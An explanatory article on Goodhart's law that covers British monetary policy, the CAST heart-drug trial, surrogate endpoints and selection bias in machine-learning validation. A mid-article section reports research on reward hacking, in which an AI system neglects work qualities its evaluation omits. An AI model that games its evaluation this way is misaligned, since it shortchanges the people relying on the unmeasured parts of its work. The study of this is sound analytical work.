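# Goodhart's law in practice: what happens when a proxy such as a validation score is optimised instead of the goal

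## What a proxy is and how optimising it can go wrong

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to guide decisions. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to examinations, hospital waiting times, staff bonuses and machine learning.

Suppose a company wants a machine learning model that sends each customer letter to the right department. Its engineers train forty versions with different settings, test each on 2,000 old letters whose correct department is known, and keep the version with the best result, 93% correct. In its first months of use, the model gets 90% right. The result fell even though nobody cheated and the test letters were real, because the engineers picked the version that did best on those 2,000 letters, and it may not be the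 best one for new letters.

The company's *goal* is to sort future letters correctly. Goals are usually hard to measure directly, in this case because the letters do not exist yet. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, here the percentage of the 2,000 old letters sorted correctly. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly someone selects, trains or rewards options for a high proxy value. Choosing the best of forty versions puts more pressure on the proxy than choosing the better of two, and a bonus for every extra percentage point would add more.

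Machine-learning teams divide their data into three parts. The model learns from the *training data*. The team keeps the *validation data* out of training and uses them to choose between models. A model's performance on them is its *validation score*, which is the 93% in the example. The team uses the *test data* only after it has chosen a model, and the *test score* then estimates real performance. If the team looks at the test score and goes back to pick a different model, the test data have become validation data. Even a test score that played no part in the choice is a proxy, because next year's letters may differ from all the old ones.

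### Goodhart's remark and the British money supply

Goodhart's 1975 remark was about the demand-for-money function, a statistical relation that explains how much money people and firms hold in terms of their real income, the price level and interest rates. They hold more when income or prices rise, and less when other assets pay more interest.

The relation mattered in London because Britain needed support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) after devaluing the pound in 1967. Goodhart (1997) recalled in his memoir *Whither Now?* that the IMF put a country's planned incomes and interest rates into a demand-for-money function and used the result to set a ceiling on credit. That procedure makes sense only if the demand for money is predictable, which the prevailing British view denied. The Bank of England assigned Goodhart, then one of its economists, to test whether it was. In 1970 he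 and his colleague Andrew Crockett published results in which the relation looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1), which leaves out time deposits, and for broad money (M3), which includes deposits that earn interest.

The Bank used this finding as one argument for ending the direct limits on credit that the main British banks had worked under, more or less continuously, since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could restrain money growth through interest rates alone and would not need the limits. The limits ended in 1971, along with the agreement by which the big banks set common interest rates.

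Within a couple of years the relation for broad money had broken down. In a 1974 Bank of England research paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The forecasts of M3 growth were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, too large to put down to chance. The M1 forecasts missed by that much in only two quarters. Over the whole period M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

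Hacche mainly blamed the reform. The big banks, now free to compete, began to bid for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed time. These counted towards M3 but not M1, so companies had a new reason to hold more M3 at any given level of income. At times a favoured company could borrow from its bank and redeposit the loan at a higher rate, which raised M3 without any extra spending. Some economists thought the authorities had let too much money into the economy, but Hacche replied that such an excess should have appeared in M1 too. Hacche then added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equations, and they explained more of M3's growth, though not all of it.

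Goodhart saw a similar pattern abroad. Demand-for-money functions performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure almost always involved the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He turned this into a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

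We cannot tell from British data alone whether relying on M3 made it unreliable, because M3 was also the aggregate that contained the deposits freed by the reform. Hacche pointed out that Canadian money behaved in much the same way after a similar banking reform in 1967. That suggests the new banking rules caused much of the problem, whichever aggregate the authorities were watching.

Most people know the law in a different form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audit in British universities and draws on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. One of her examples is the examination, which becomes worse at telling candidates apart as high marks become the expectation. Strathern was describing what happens when institutions judge people by a measure, which gives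 those people a reason to push it up, whereas Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities. M3 was still a correct count of the deposits in it, but it was no longer a reliable guide to incomes and inflation. The companies that redeposited their loans did so for the interest and had no reason to care what happened to M3.

Both sentences are too strong as universal claims. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, offers hand-washing as a counterexample to Goodhart's sentence. Populations that washed their hands more had less infectious disease, so governments promoted hand-washing, and the correlation held.

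### Campbell's law and the Lucas critique

In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) made a broader claim than either. He argued that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the school achievement test, which can be a good indicator when teachers aim at general competence. When they aim at the scores instead, the scores lose their value as an indicator and the teaching gets worse. Strathern's sentence covers only the damage to the measure, but Campbell's law also includes damage to the thing measured, which is usually more serious.

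There is also good reason to think Campbell noticed the problem before Goodhart. Campbell's paper came out in December 1976, after the Sydney conference, but according to its opening note he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974, though that version may not have contained the famous sentence. Campbell had hinted at the problem earlier, in *Reforms as experiments* (1969), where he observed that most administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. David Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that the two men noticed the problem independently and that Campbell did so first.

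The Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, adds another reason for the breakdown. The relations in an economic model reflect people's decisions, and people take current policy into account when they decide. Unintended Consequences quotes Lucas's conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". To forecast the effect of a new policy, an economist therefore needs to model what people want and know, and use that model to work out how they would respond to the new policy.

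Goodhart agrees that this is the core of his law, but thinks the law is slightly broader because the authorities change their behaviour too. Officials who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, and may choose not to notice when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy and a goal can diverge, which none of these formulations separates.

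- The *regressional effect*: anyone who selects on a noisy proxy also selects for luck, so the winner's score overstates its quality. The student with the top mark in one examination was probably good and also had a good day, and will tend to do a little less well in the next.
- The *extremal effect*: strong selection reaches unusual cases in which the proxy no longer goes with the goal. Among ordinary runners more weekly miles go with better fitness, but a coach who picks the runner with the most miles of all may get one who is exhausted.
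- The *causal effect*: an intervention raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the goal. A head teacher who adds five marks to every paper raises the school's average, and no pupil has learned anything more.
- The *adversarial effect*: another agent with its own aims acts on the proxy because someone is using it. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it.

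The mechanisms often occur together, and the same act can be classified differently depending on who performs it. A head teacher who wants to know how much pupils have learned but alters their marks produces the causal effect, while a class teacher who alters them because the head rewards high averages produces the adversarial one. The British monetary case fits the causal effect best, because a change of policy raised M3 through deposit rates rather than through people's incomes. The founding example of Goodhart's law was therefore not mainly a case of gaming, although most people now use the term to mean gaming. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, only the regressional effect is unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for error.

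The mechanism alone doesn't show how bad the result will be. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses an adversarial case with a fairly mild result. A statistician fits a scoring formula to honest past data and publishes it, and future applicants can then inflate their own figures at some cost. If that cost depends only on the size of the change, every applicant inflates by the same amount. All the scores are then too high by the same margin, so the ranking is unchanged and the statistician can correct the predictions by subtracting a constant. The applicants still bear the cost of manipulation but gain nothing from it. To make the correction, the statistician also needs to know what manipulation costs, which may be difficult in practice.

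### Three outcomes

People mean different things when they say a measure has "stopped working". In the letters example, suppose the engineers train hundreds more versions and push the validation score from 93% to 94% and then 95%. The made-up figures below show three things that could happen to the model's performance in use.

| Outcome | In use, at a validation score of 93% | At 94% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
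| The score overstates the gain | 90.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Further optimisation stops helping | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Further optimisation does harm | 90.0% | 89.0% | 87.0% |

Each case calls for a different response. If the score only overstates the gain, the engineers should expect a smaller improvement than it shows and continue while that improvement is worth the cost. If the goal has stalled, more searching wastes money but does not make the model worse. If the goal is falling, they should go back to an earlier version. The validation scores are identical in all three rows, so the engineers need some other measure of the goal to tell which row applies.

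*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) formalises similar distinctions. It models optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold, then raising that threshold as far as possible. There is no Goodhart effect if the goal's value approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative throughout. In the "benign" case, the goal's value still approaches its maximum, but the proxy and the goal are no longer correlated among the remaining options. In the "weak" case, the goal's average value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum.

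The benign case arises, for example, when the goal and the error in the proxy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Among the very best scorers, the score then barely helps to tell who is better, yet raising the threshold still raises the average quality of those who pass. So Strathern's sentence can be true of a measure that is still worth pursuing. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of their strong case in which the error can be enormous and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, so searching for extreme scores finds the worst options.

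Their categories describe what happens in the limit, so a practical user has to be a little stricter. If performance on the goal rises, peaks and then falls back to a middling level, their definition counts the case as "weak", even though optimising past the peak did harm.

Overfitting in machine learning is one example of how optimising a proxy can go wrong. A flexible model can fit its training examples so closely that it learns their random quirks along with the general pattern. Performance on the training data is the proxy, and performance on new data is the goal. As training continues, the training score keeps improving, while performance on new data typically improves more slowly, then levels off, and in many cases then declines. The usual precaution is to track the validation score during training and keep the version of the model with the highest score, which puts optimisation pressure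 on the validation score instead.

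## Choosing a measure: does raising it raise the goal?

The validation score in the letters example measured the task the company cared about, but many proxies measure something else. People adopt them because they have correlated with the goal in the past. Children who have more books at home tend to read better, so a council could reasonably count books to find the children who need help. If it posts every family a box of books to raise the count, reading will improve only if the books themselves help. Perhaps parents who buy books also read aloud to their children, and that is why the children read better.

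A correlation between the proxy and the goal is enough for predicting or selecting, but someone who wants to improve the goal by raising the proxy needs to know how their particular way of raising it affects the goal.

### Where the intervention acts

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the causal effect into three patterns, according to where the person using the measure intervenes.

One way to raise a measure is to act on a *shared cause* of the measure and the goal. For example, pupils' scores on two tests may be correlated partly because exam technique helps with both. If a teacher trains every pupil in exam technique, scores on both tests may rise. But the pupils then differ less in technique, so scores on the first test predict scores on the second less well. This does no harm, though further effort guided by the first test will probably achieve less.

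Another way to change the measure without changing the goal is to act on an *intermediary*, which the goal influences and which in turn influences the measure. For example, an infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. Paracetamol lowers the temperature and the reading but doesn't treat the infection.

The heart drug milrinone may be a more serious case. A failing heart pumps less blood, so the patient tires sooner. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that milrinone increased the amount of blood the heart pumped and let patients exercise for longer. But in a randomised trial, 29% of patients on milrinone died, compared with 23% on placebo. If milrinone had only improved those two measures, the death rate would have stayed the same, so the drug probably also did harm in some other way.

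The crudest approach is to act on the *measure itself*, by holding the thermometer under a cold tap or, like the head teacher in the earlier example, adding marks to every paper.

These failures can happen even when people know how the measure relates to the goal. A planner may know exactly how much power a windmill produces at each wind speed, but windmills slow the wind, so a valley full of them may produce less power than the planner expected.

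### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, which start early in the heart's lower chambers, before the next regular beat. In the 1980s, doctors had good reasons to think that suppressing these extra beats would save lives. Fleming and DeMets put the risk of cardiac death at almost four times higher in patients with these irregular rhythms. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, noted that frequent extra beats predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped. Doctors also had a mechanism, since extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping.

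Drug companies had developed medicines that suppressed the beats. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, for dangerous or troublesome rhythms, but doctors also prescribed them to patients whose extra beats caused no symptoms. By April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them.

The direct evidence on deaths was thin. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they have many effects besides steadying the rhythm. According to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, no trial of another anti-arrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit. Those trials were mostly small, and most had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, so believers in the drugs could dismiss them. A pilot study of 500 patients found that drugs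 could suppress the beats but was too small to measure their effect on deaths. Many doctors thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) nevertheless began the full trial, known as CAST, at 27 centres in June 1987. It enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms from them, and hearts that pumped less well than normal. Each patient first took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that worked. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, according to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Of the 2,309 people recruited by the end of March 1989, 1,727 had reached that stage. The investigators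 then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

This design gave the proxy every chance. Everyone in the comparison had already shown that a drug could suppress their extra beats.

In April 1989, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide groups. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on these drugs at 2.5 times the risk on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The final count below comes from NEJM Journal Watch's summary, *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), and Fleming and DeMets's breakdown.

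| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from irregular rhythms | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Other deaths | 20 (2.6%) | 10 (1.3%) |

The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and stopped early again in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment.

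The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths from irregular rhythms, so they must have affected survival in a way that counting extra beats did not measure. Maloney suggested that a drug could turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation easier to set off when part of the heart was short of blood. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a 2025 review, attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and to poor blood supply, which doctors at the time seldom corrected.

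CAST shows that the goal can get worse even when a measure correlates strongly with it, the mechanism linking them is believable, and there is an effective way to move the measure. It does not show that the extra beats were harmless, because suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs killed a larger number. It also does not show that the drugs are dangerous for everyone with heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that guidelines have stretched the result well beyond the heart-attack survivors in the trial.

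The same measure can also work for one treatment and fail for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths from all causes by 30%. Whether cholesterol is a good proxy for survival therefore depends on how one lowers it.

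### How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size in place of survival. Using one can make a trial shorter, smaller and cheaper. Fleming and DeMets warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," and statisticians have spent decades working out what makes a measurement a valid surrogate.

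The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. The surrogate (S) must be correlated with the outcome (Y), and it must also capture the whole effect of the treatment (T) on that outcome. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives the central condition as T ⊥ Y | S, which means that among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received does not help predict the outcome. To check this, a statistician predicts the outcome from the treatment alone, then adds the surrogate to the equation. If the surrogate captures the whole effect, the treatment's own contribution drops to zero.

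In CAST, the number of extra heartbeats failed as a proxy for survival. The drugs reduced extra beats, but the patients taking them did not die less often, so survival did not depend only on how many extra beats a patient had.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a surrogate can meet Prentice's criterion, or several stricter ones that followed, and still be subject to what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. These invented figures show how this can happen.

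| Surrogate level | Patients who survive | Share of placebo group | Share of drug group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (low) | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 1 (medium) | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 (high) | 90% | 10% | 40% |

Survival depends only on the surrogate level, not on the patient's group, so the criterion holds. The drug raises the average level from 0.8 to 1.0, but survival falls from 75% to 70%. Many patients go from medium to high, which doesn't improve their survival, while more patients end up at the low level, where most die. An average can hide this, so it helps to check which patients' levels rose and which fell.

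A more basic weakness of Prentice's test is that investigators randomise the treatment but not the surrogate, so a patient's surrogate value may reflect how ill that patient already was. Statistical adjustment can correct only for measured differences.

The approach that has largely replaced it compares treatment effects across trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes individual-level association, which is whether patients with better surrogate values do better, from trial-level association, which is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Statisticians measure trial-level association by treating each randomised trial as one data point and calculating R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate account for.

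Breast cancer trials show that a measure can predict how patients fare but be a poor guide to which treatments help them. Some patients have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no invasive cancer left, which is called a complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, progression or death of the others. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so how much a treatment increased the number of complete responses barely predicted how much it delayed relapse or death.

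Buyse and colleagues give several possible reasons. Patients with milder disease may both respond better and live longer, whatever the treatment. A drug may also have direct effects on survival. And doctors act on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear, those patients' survival moves closer to that of the others, and the difference between the original treatments shrinks. This can make a surrogate unreliable even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it.

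Other surrogates predict the goal well. For drugs that target HER2-positive breast cancer, an aggressive type, the time patients live without the disease returning predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. It takes about six years for 20% of these patients to relapse or die and about thirteen for 20% to die, so the surrogate can halve the wait for a result.

Trial-level evidence requires many finished trials that measured the real outcome, and the surrogate was supposed to avoid the expense of running them. The evidence can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 for the time before the cancer progressed, from ten trials in an era when patients had few further treatments available. A later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. The relation may also fail for a drug that works in a new way, because none of the old trials tested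 anything like it.

R² is also an imperfect test of validity. In simulations of cancer screening, *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* found that effects on an invalid surrogate could correlate with effects on mortality across trials, and that the correlation could be well below 1 for a valid surrogate. In practice, many decisions rely on surrogates with no reported measure of association. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2024) examined cancer appraisals by NICE, which advises on which treatments the English health service should fund, and found a reported measure for only 6 of 37 surrogate endpoints.

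The FDA accepts complete response in breast cancer as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, which is enough for accelerated approval, but it requires evidence on long-term outcomes before granting full approval. This is a sensible way to use a doubtful proxy when delay does harm, provided someone collects the later evidence.

### What the measure leaves out

Survival is a single outcome. Most goals have several parts, and a measure usually covers only some of them.

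Suppose a library splits 10 hours of staff time a week between lending (x hours) and reading groups (y hours), so x + y = 10. Both have diminishing returns, and their total value to the public is √x + √y. The council measures only the value of lending, √x. The library starts with one hour on lending and nine on reading groups.

| Hours on lending (x) | Hours on groups (y) | Proxy (√x) | Goal (√x + √y) |
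|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises with every hour moved to lending, but the goal rises only until the hours are equal. It returns to its starting value at nine hours of lending and then drops sharply. The tenth hour adds 0.16 to the proxy and lowers the goal by 0.84. Moving a little time to lending gains about 1/(2√x) per hour and loses about 1/(2√y), so it raises the goal only while x is smaller than y. If the library had started with five hours on each, raising the proxy would have lowered the goal from the start.

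*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version. In its model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine is given a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher.

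Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If any were above its minimum, the machine could cut it a little, use the freed resources on a measured attribute and score higher.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level. The first is that, for any level of overall value, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. This roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns combined with limited resources are typically enough to meet this condition. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough.

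The library's loss is limited because reading groups cannot get fewer than zero hours, and at zero the lending is still worth 3.16. If the value were log x + log y instead, it would fall without limit as y approached zero, which is closer to the case of a person who trades away food or sleep.

The theorem describes the end of the process but does not establish how soon the goal peaks, and a machine that stops early may do a lot of good. It also assumes that the machine uses omitted attributes only as a source of resources. The damage may be much smaller where measured and unmeasured qualities improve together, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and clearer.

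Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant. If the machine can do this, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but it means protecting things nobody has listed. The second is to keep changing the proxy so that it rewards whatever is currently most valuable per unit of resources. The library would reward lending at first and stop when the hours were equal. This works if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to correct it, and it requires them to know which attribute matters most at each point.

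A later model drops the assumption that the agent cares only about the proxy. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the true goal, drives the system's behaviour. A quality with true weight w and evaluation weight r gets an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if it does not. The system then spends too little effort on the uncovered qualities, and the result is worse than the best possible one. In 1991, economists had proved much the same about employees with several tasks.

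In the library, with the weights equal to 1 and λ = 0.5, lending has an effective weight of 1 and reading groups 0.5. Staff then spend eight hours on lending and two on groups, for a value of 4.24. This is below the best possible 4.47 but above the starting value of 4. With λ = 0.9, they spend about 9.9 hours on lending, and the value falls to 3.46. So the distortion Wang and Huang call "inevitable" is a loss compared with a perfect allocation, which no real measure produces. Whether using the measure is worse than having none depends on λ and the starting point.

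They also propose dividing each quality's effective weight by its true weight to predict which qualities a system will neglect. The ratio indicates neglect relative to the ideal, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere. Their further claim that a higher ratio means more effort holds only when the true weights are equal. With λ = 0.5, an unmeasured quality with a true weight of 4 has an effective weight of 2 and a ratio of 0.5, but it gets more effort than a measured quality whose weights are both 1, giving a ratio of 1.

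When a system uses many tools, each pair of tools can fail in its own way. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 20 make 190, so an evaluation that grows only in proportion to the number of tools covers a shrinking share of these possible failures.

### Questions to ask before adopting a measure

Suppose the letters company is thinking of judging its sorting system by how few letters the departments send back as misdirected. Before adopting that measure, it could ask:

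- **Will we use it to choose or to change something?** Comparing two sorting systems by returned letters needs only a stable correlation. Telling staff to reduce returns needs evidence about what they will do.
- **What are all the ways to raise it, and which is cheapest?** Returns fall if the sorting improves, but also if the return form gets longer or departments quietly throw stray letters away.
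- **Has anyone raised it this way before and then measured the goal?** A trial in a few departments, with someone tracing where the letters ended up, is worth more than years of records from before returns counted for anything.
- **Could the method affect the goal by another route?** A system that holds back doubtful letters for checking might cut returns and delay urgent mail.
- **What does the measure leave out, and how bad could that get?** A slow reply to a routine enquiry is a nuisance. A missed legal deadline may cost more than every correctly sorted letter saves.
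- **Do we have too little of the measured thing now?** If a third of letters come back, pushing on returns will probably help for some time. If one in a thousand does, the effort may be better spent elsewhere.
- **What change would make our evidence out of date?** New departments, a new type of letter or a different kind of sorting system would each be a reason to run the trial again.

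## Picking the best validation score: how much of it is luck

A measure can do well on all of these questions and still mislead anyone who uses it to choose. The letters company validates each version on only 2,000 letters, so the winning version's score is probably partly luck. This regressional effect follows from simple arithmetic, and a team can estimate its size before starting.

### How much of a high score to believe

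Suppose a model's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its true quality and E is an independent error. Across all the models a team might try, Q follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²(quality), and E follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ²(noise). The team sees a score s and wants to know what quality to expect.

Because quality and error are independent, the variance of S is σ²(quality) + σ²(noise). The covariance of Q and S is just σ²(quality), since quality is the only part they have in common. Let λ be the covariance divided by the variance:

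λ = σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(noise))

The quantity Q − λS then has zero covariance with S, which for these bell-shaped variables means that it is independent of S. Seeing the score therefore does not change its average, μ − λμ. Adding λs back gives the expected quality:

E[Q | S = s] = μ + λ(s − μ)

In other words, the team should believe a fraction λ of the model's lead over the average and put the rest down to luck.

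Suppose the models have an average true accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the team scores each one on 1,000 validation items. A model that is truly 80% accurate gets each item right with probability 0.8, so its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 points. The variances are 1 for true accuracy and 1.6 for noise, so the share of the variance in scores that comes from true accuracy is λ = 1/2.6, or about 0.38. A model that scores 84% then has an expected accuracy of about 81.5%. With 10,000 items, λ would be 0.86 and the expected accuracy of a model with the same score would be 83.4%.

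*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves this formula and notes that expected quality always rises with the score if the regressional effect is the only problem. The top scorer is then still the choice with the highest expected quality, and the team's only mistake would be to assume it is as good as its score suggests.

### The best of a hundred equally good models

When all the models are equally good, λ is zero and the scores differ only by luck. Suppose a team compares 100 models that are all truly 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the best score will be about 80 + 2.5 × 1.26 = 83.2%, although the model that achieved it is still only 80% accurate.

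| Models compared, all truly 80% accurate | Expected best score on 1,000 items | On 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which researchers tuned models on data with no real pattern. The winning models could only guess, yet their validation scores were much better than guessing should produce.

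By the same arithmetic, luck adds at most about 1.5 points, on average, to the winner's score at the letters company, which had 40 versions and 2,000 letters. The company's result fell by 3 points, so the new letters probably also differ from the old ones.

If the team also tests its current default model, which has a true accuracy of 82%, the default's score on 1,000 items will usually fall between about 81% and 83%. The best of the hundred other models will score about 83.2%. The default scores highest only about one time in five, and otherwise the team replaces it with a model that is 2 points worse. With 10,000 items, the default would nearly always score highest.

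The rule that the top scorer is the best bet assumes that all the models come from one population with a common mean. The default does not come from that population, perhaps because engineers have refined it for years, so the rule doesn't cover it. A team that ranks the default against a hundred untested models by a single score ignores everything else it knows about the default.

### Errors that all the models share

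These figures are too pessimistic for most real comparisons, because teams usually score all their models on the same items. If the sample contains many easy letters, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between models can change which one comes first.

If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the part specific to each model has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the full standard error. With ρ = 0.75, that is half the full standard error, so the best of the hundred equal models scores about 81.6% on average instead of 83.2%, and the 82% default gets the highest score nearly three times in four.

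Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much selection inflates scores. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, with eight model designs per task. For each design they drew 30 random combinations of settings, then picked the best by validation score and the best by test score. They repeated this 30 times with fresh data splits. On average, picking by test score instead of validation score raised the reported test score by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, depending on the design and the task. In 35 of the 40 pairings of design and task, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

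The inflation had little effect on the ranking when every design had the same advantage. On three tasks, tuning all eight designs on the test data gave the same ranking as tuning them on the validation data. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. But when the researchers tuned one design on the test data and its rivals on the validation data, that design moved up the ranking in 18 of the 40 cases. So a ranking can be sound even though every score in it is too high, provided each competitor had the same number of tries on the same items.

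### Overtuning

*Hyperparameters* are settings that engineers fix before training, such as how large a decision tree may grow. They often try hundreds of combinations and keep the one with the best validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examined how often such a search ends with a worse model than one it had already found.

At any point in a search, the leader is the combination with the best validation score so far. *Overtuning* is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader so far. If it is above zero, the team replaced a better model with one that had a better validation score.

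To compare searches on different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this loss by the largest true improvement that any leader made over the first combination tried. Suppose the true error is 20% for the first combination, 16% for a later leader and 17% for the final leader. The team has lost 1 point of a possible 4-point gain, so the relative overtuning is 0.25. If the final leader's true error were 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the team would have done better to keep the first combination.

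A gap between validation and test scores can occur without overtuning. If the validation score overstates the performance of every leading model by 3 points, the team will expect too much of its final model but may still have chosen the best one.

In a reanalysis of seven public collections of search records with both validation and test results, about 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first combination tried. The collections differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and wiped out the whole gain in over 15%.

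The 10% figure excludes the roughly 38.5% of searches in which no leader beat the first combination's test result by at least 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy). The researchers left these out because dividing by a gain close to zero gives meaningless ratios, but some of these searches may also have ended below their starting point. However, the method probably overstates overtuning a little, because the test data are also a sample and the best test result among several leaders is partly luck.

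Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 searches from one collection to find out what makes overtuning more likely. Each search tried 500 random combinations on a task with two possible answers. Some searches split the data once, using one part for training and the rest for scoring. Others used *five-fold cross-validation*, which divides the data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, and averages the results. The table converts the researchers' estimates into odds.

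| Change | Odds of any overtuning |
|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 47% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 25% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | 38% lower |
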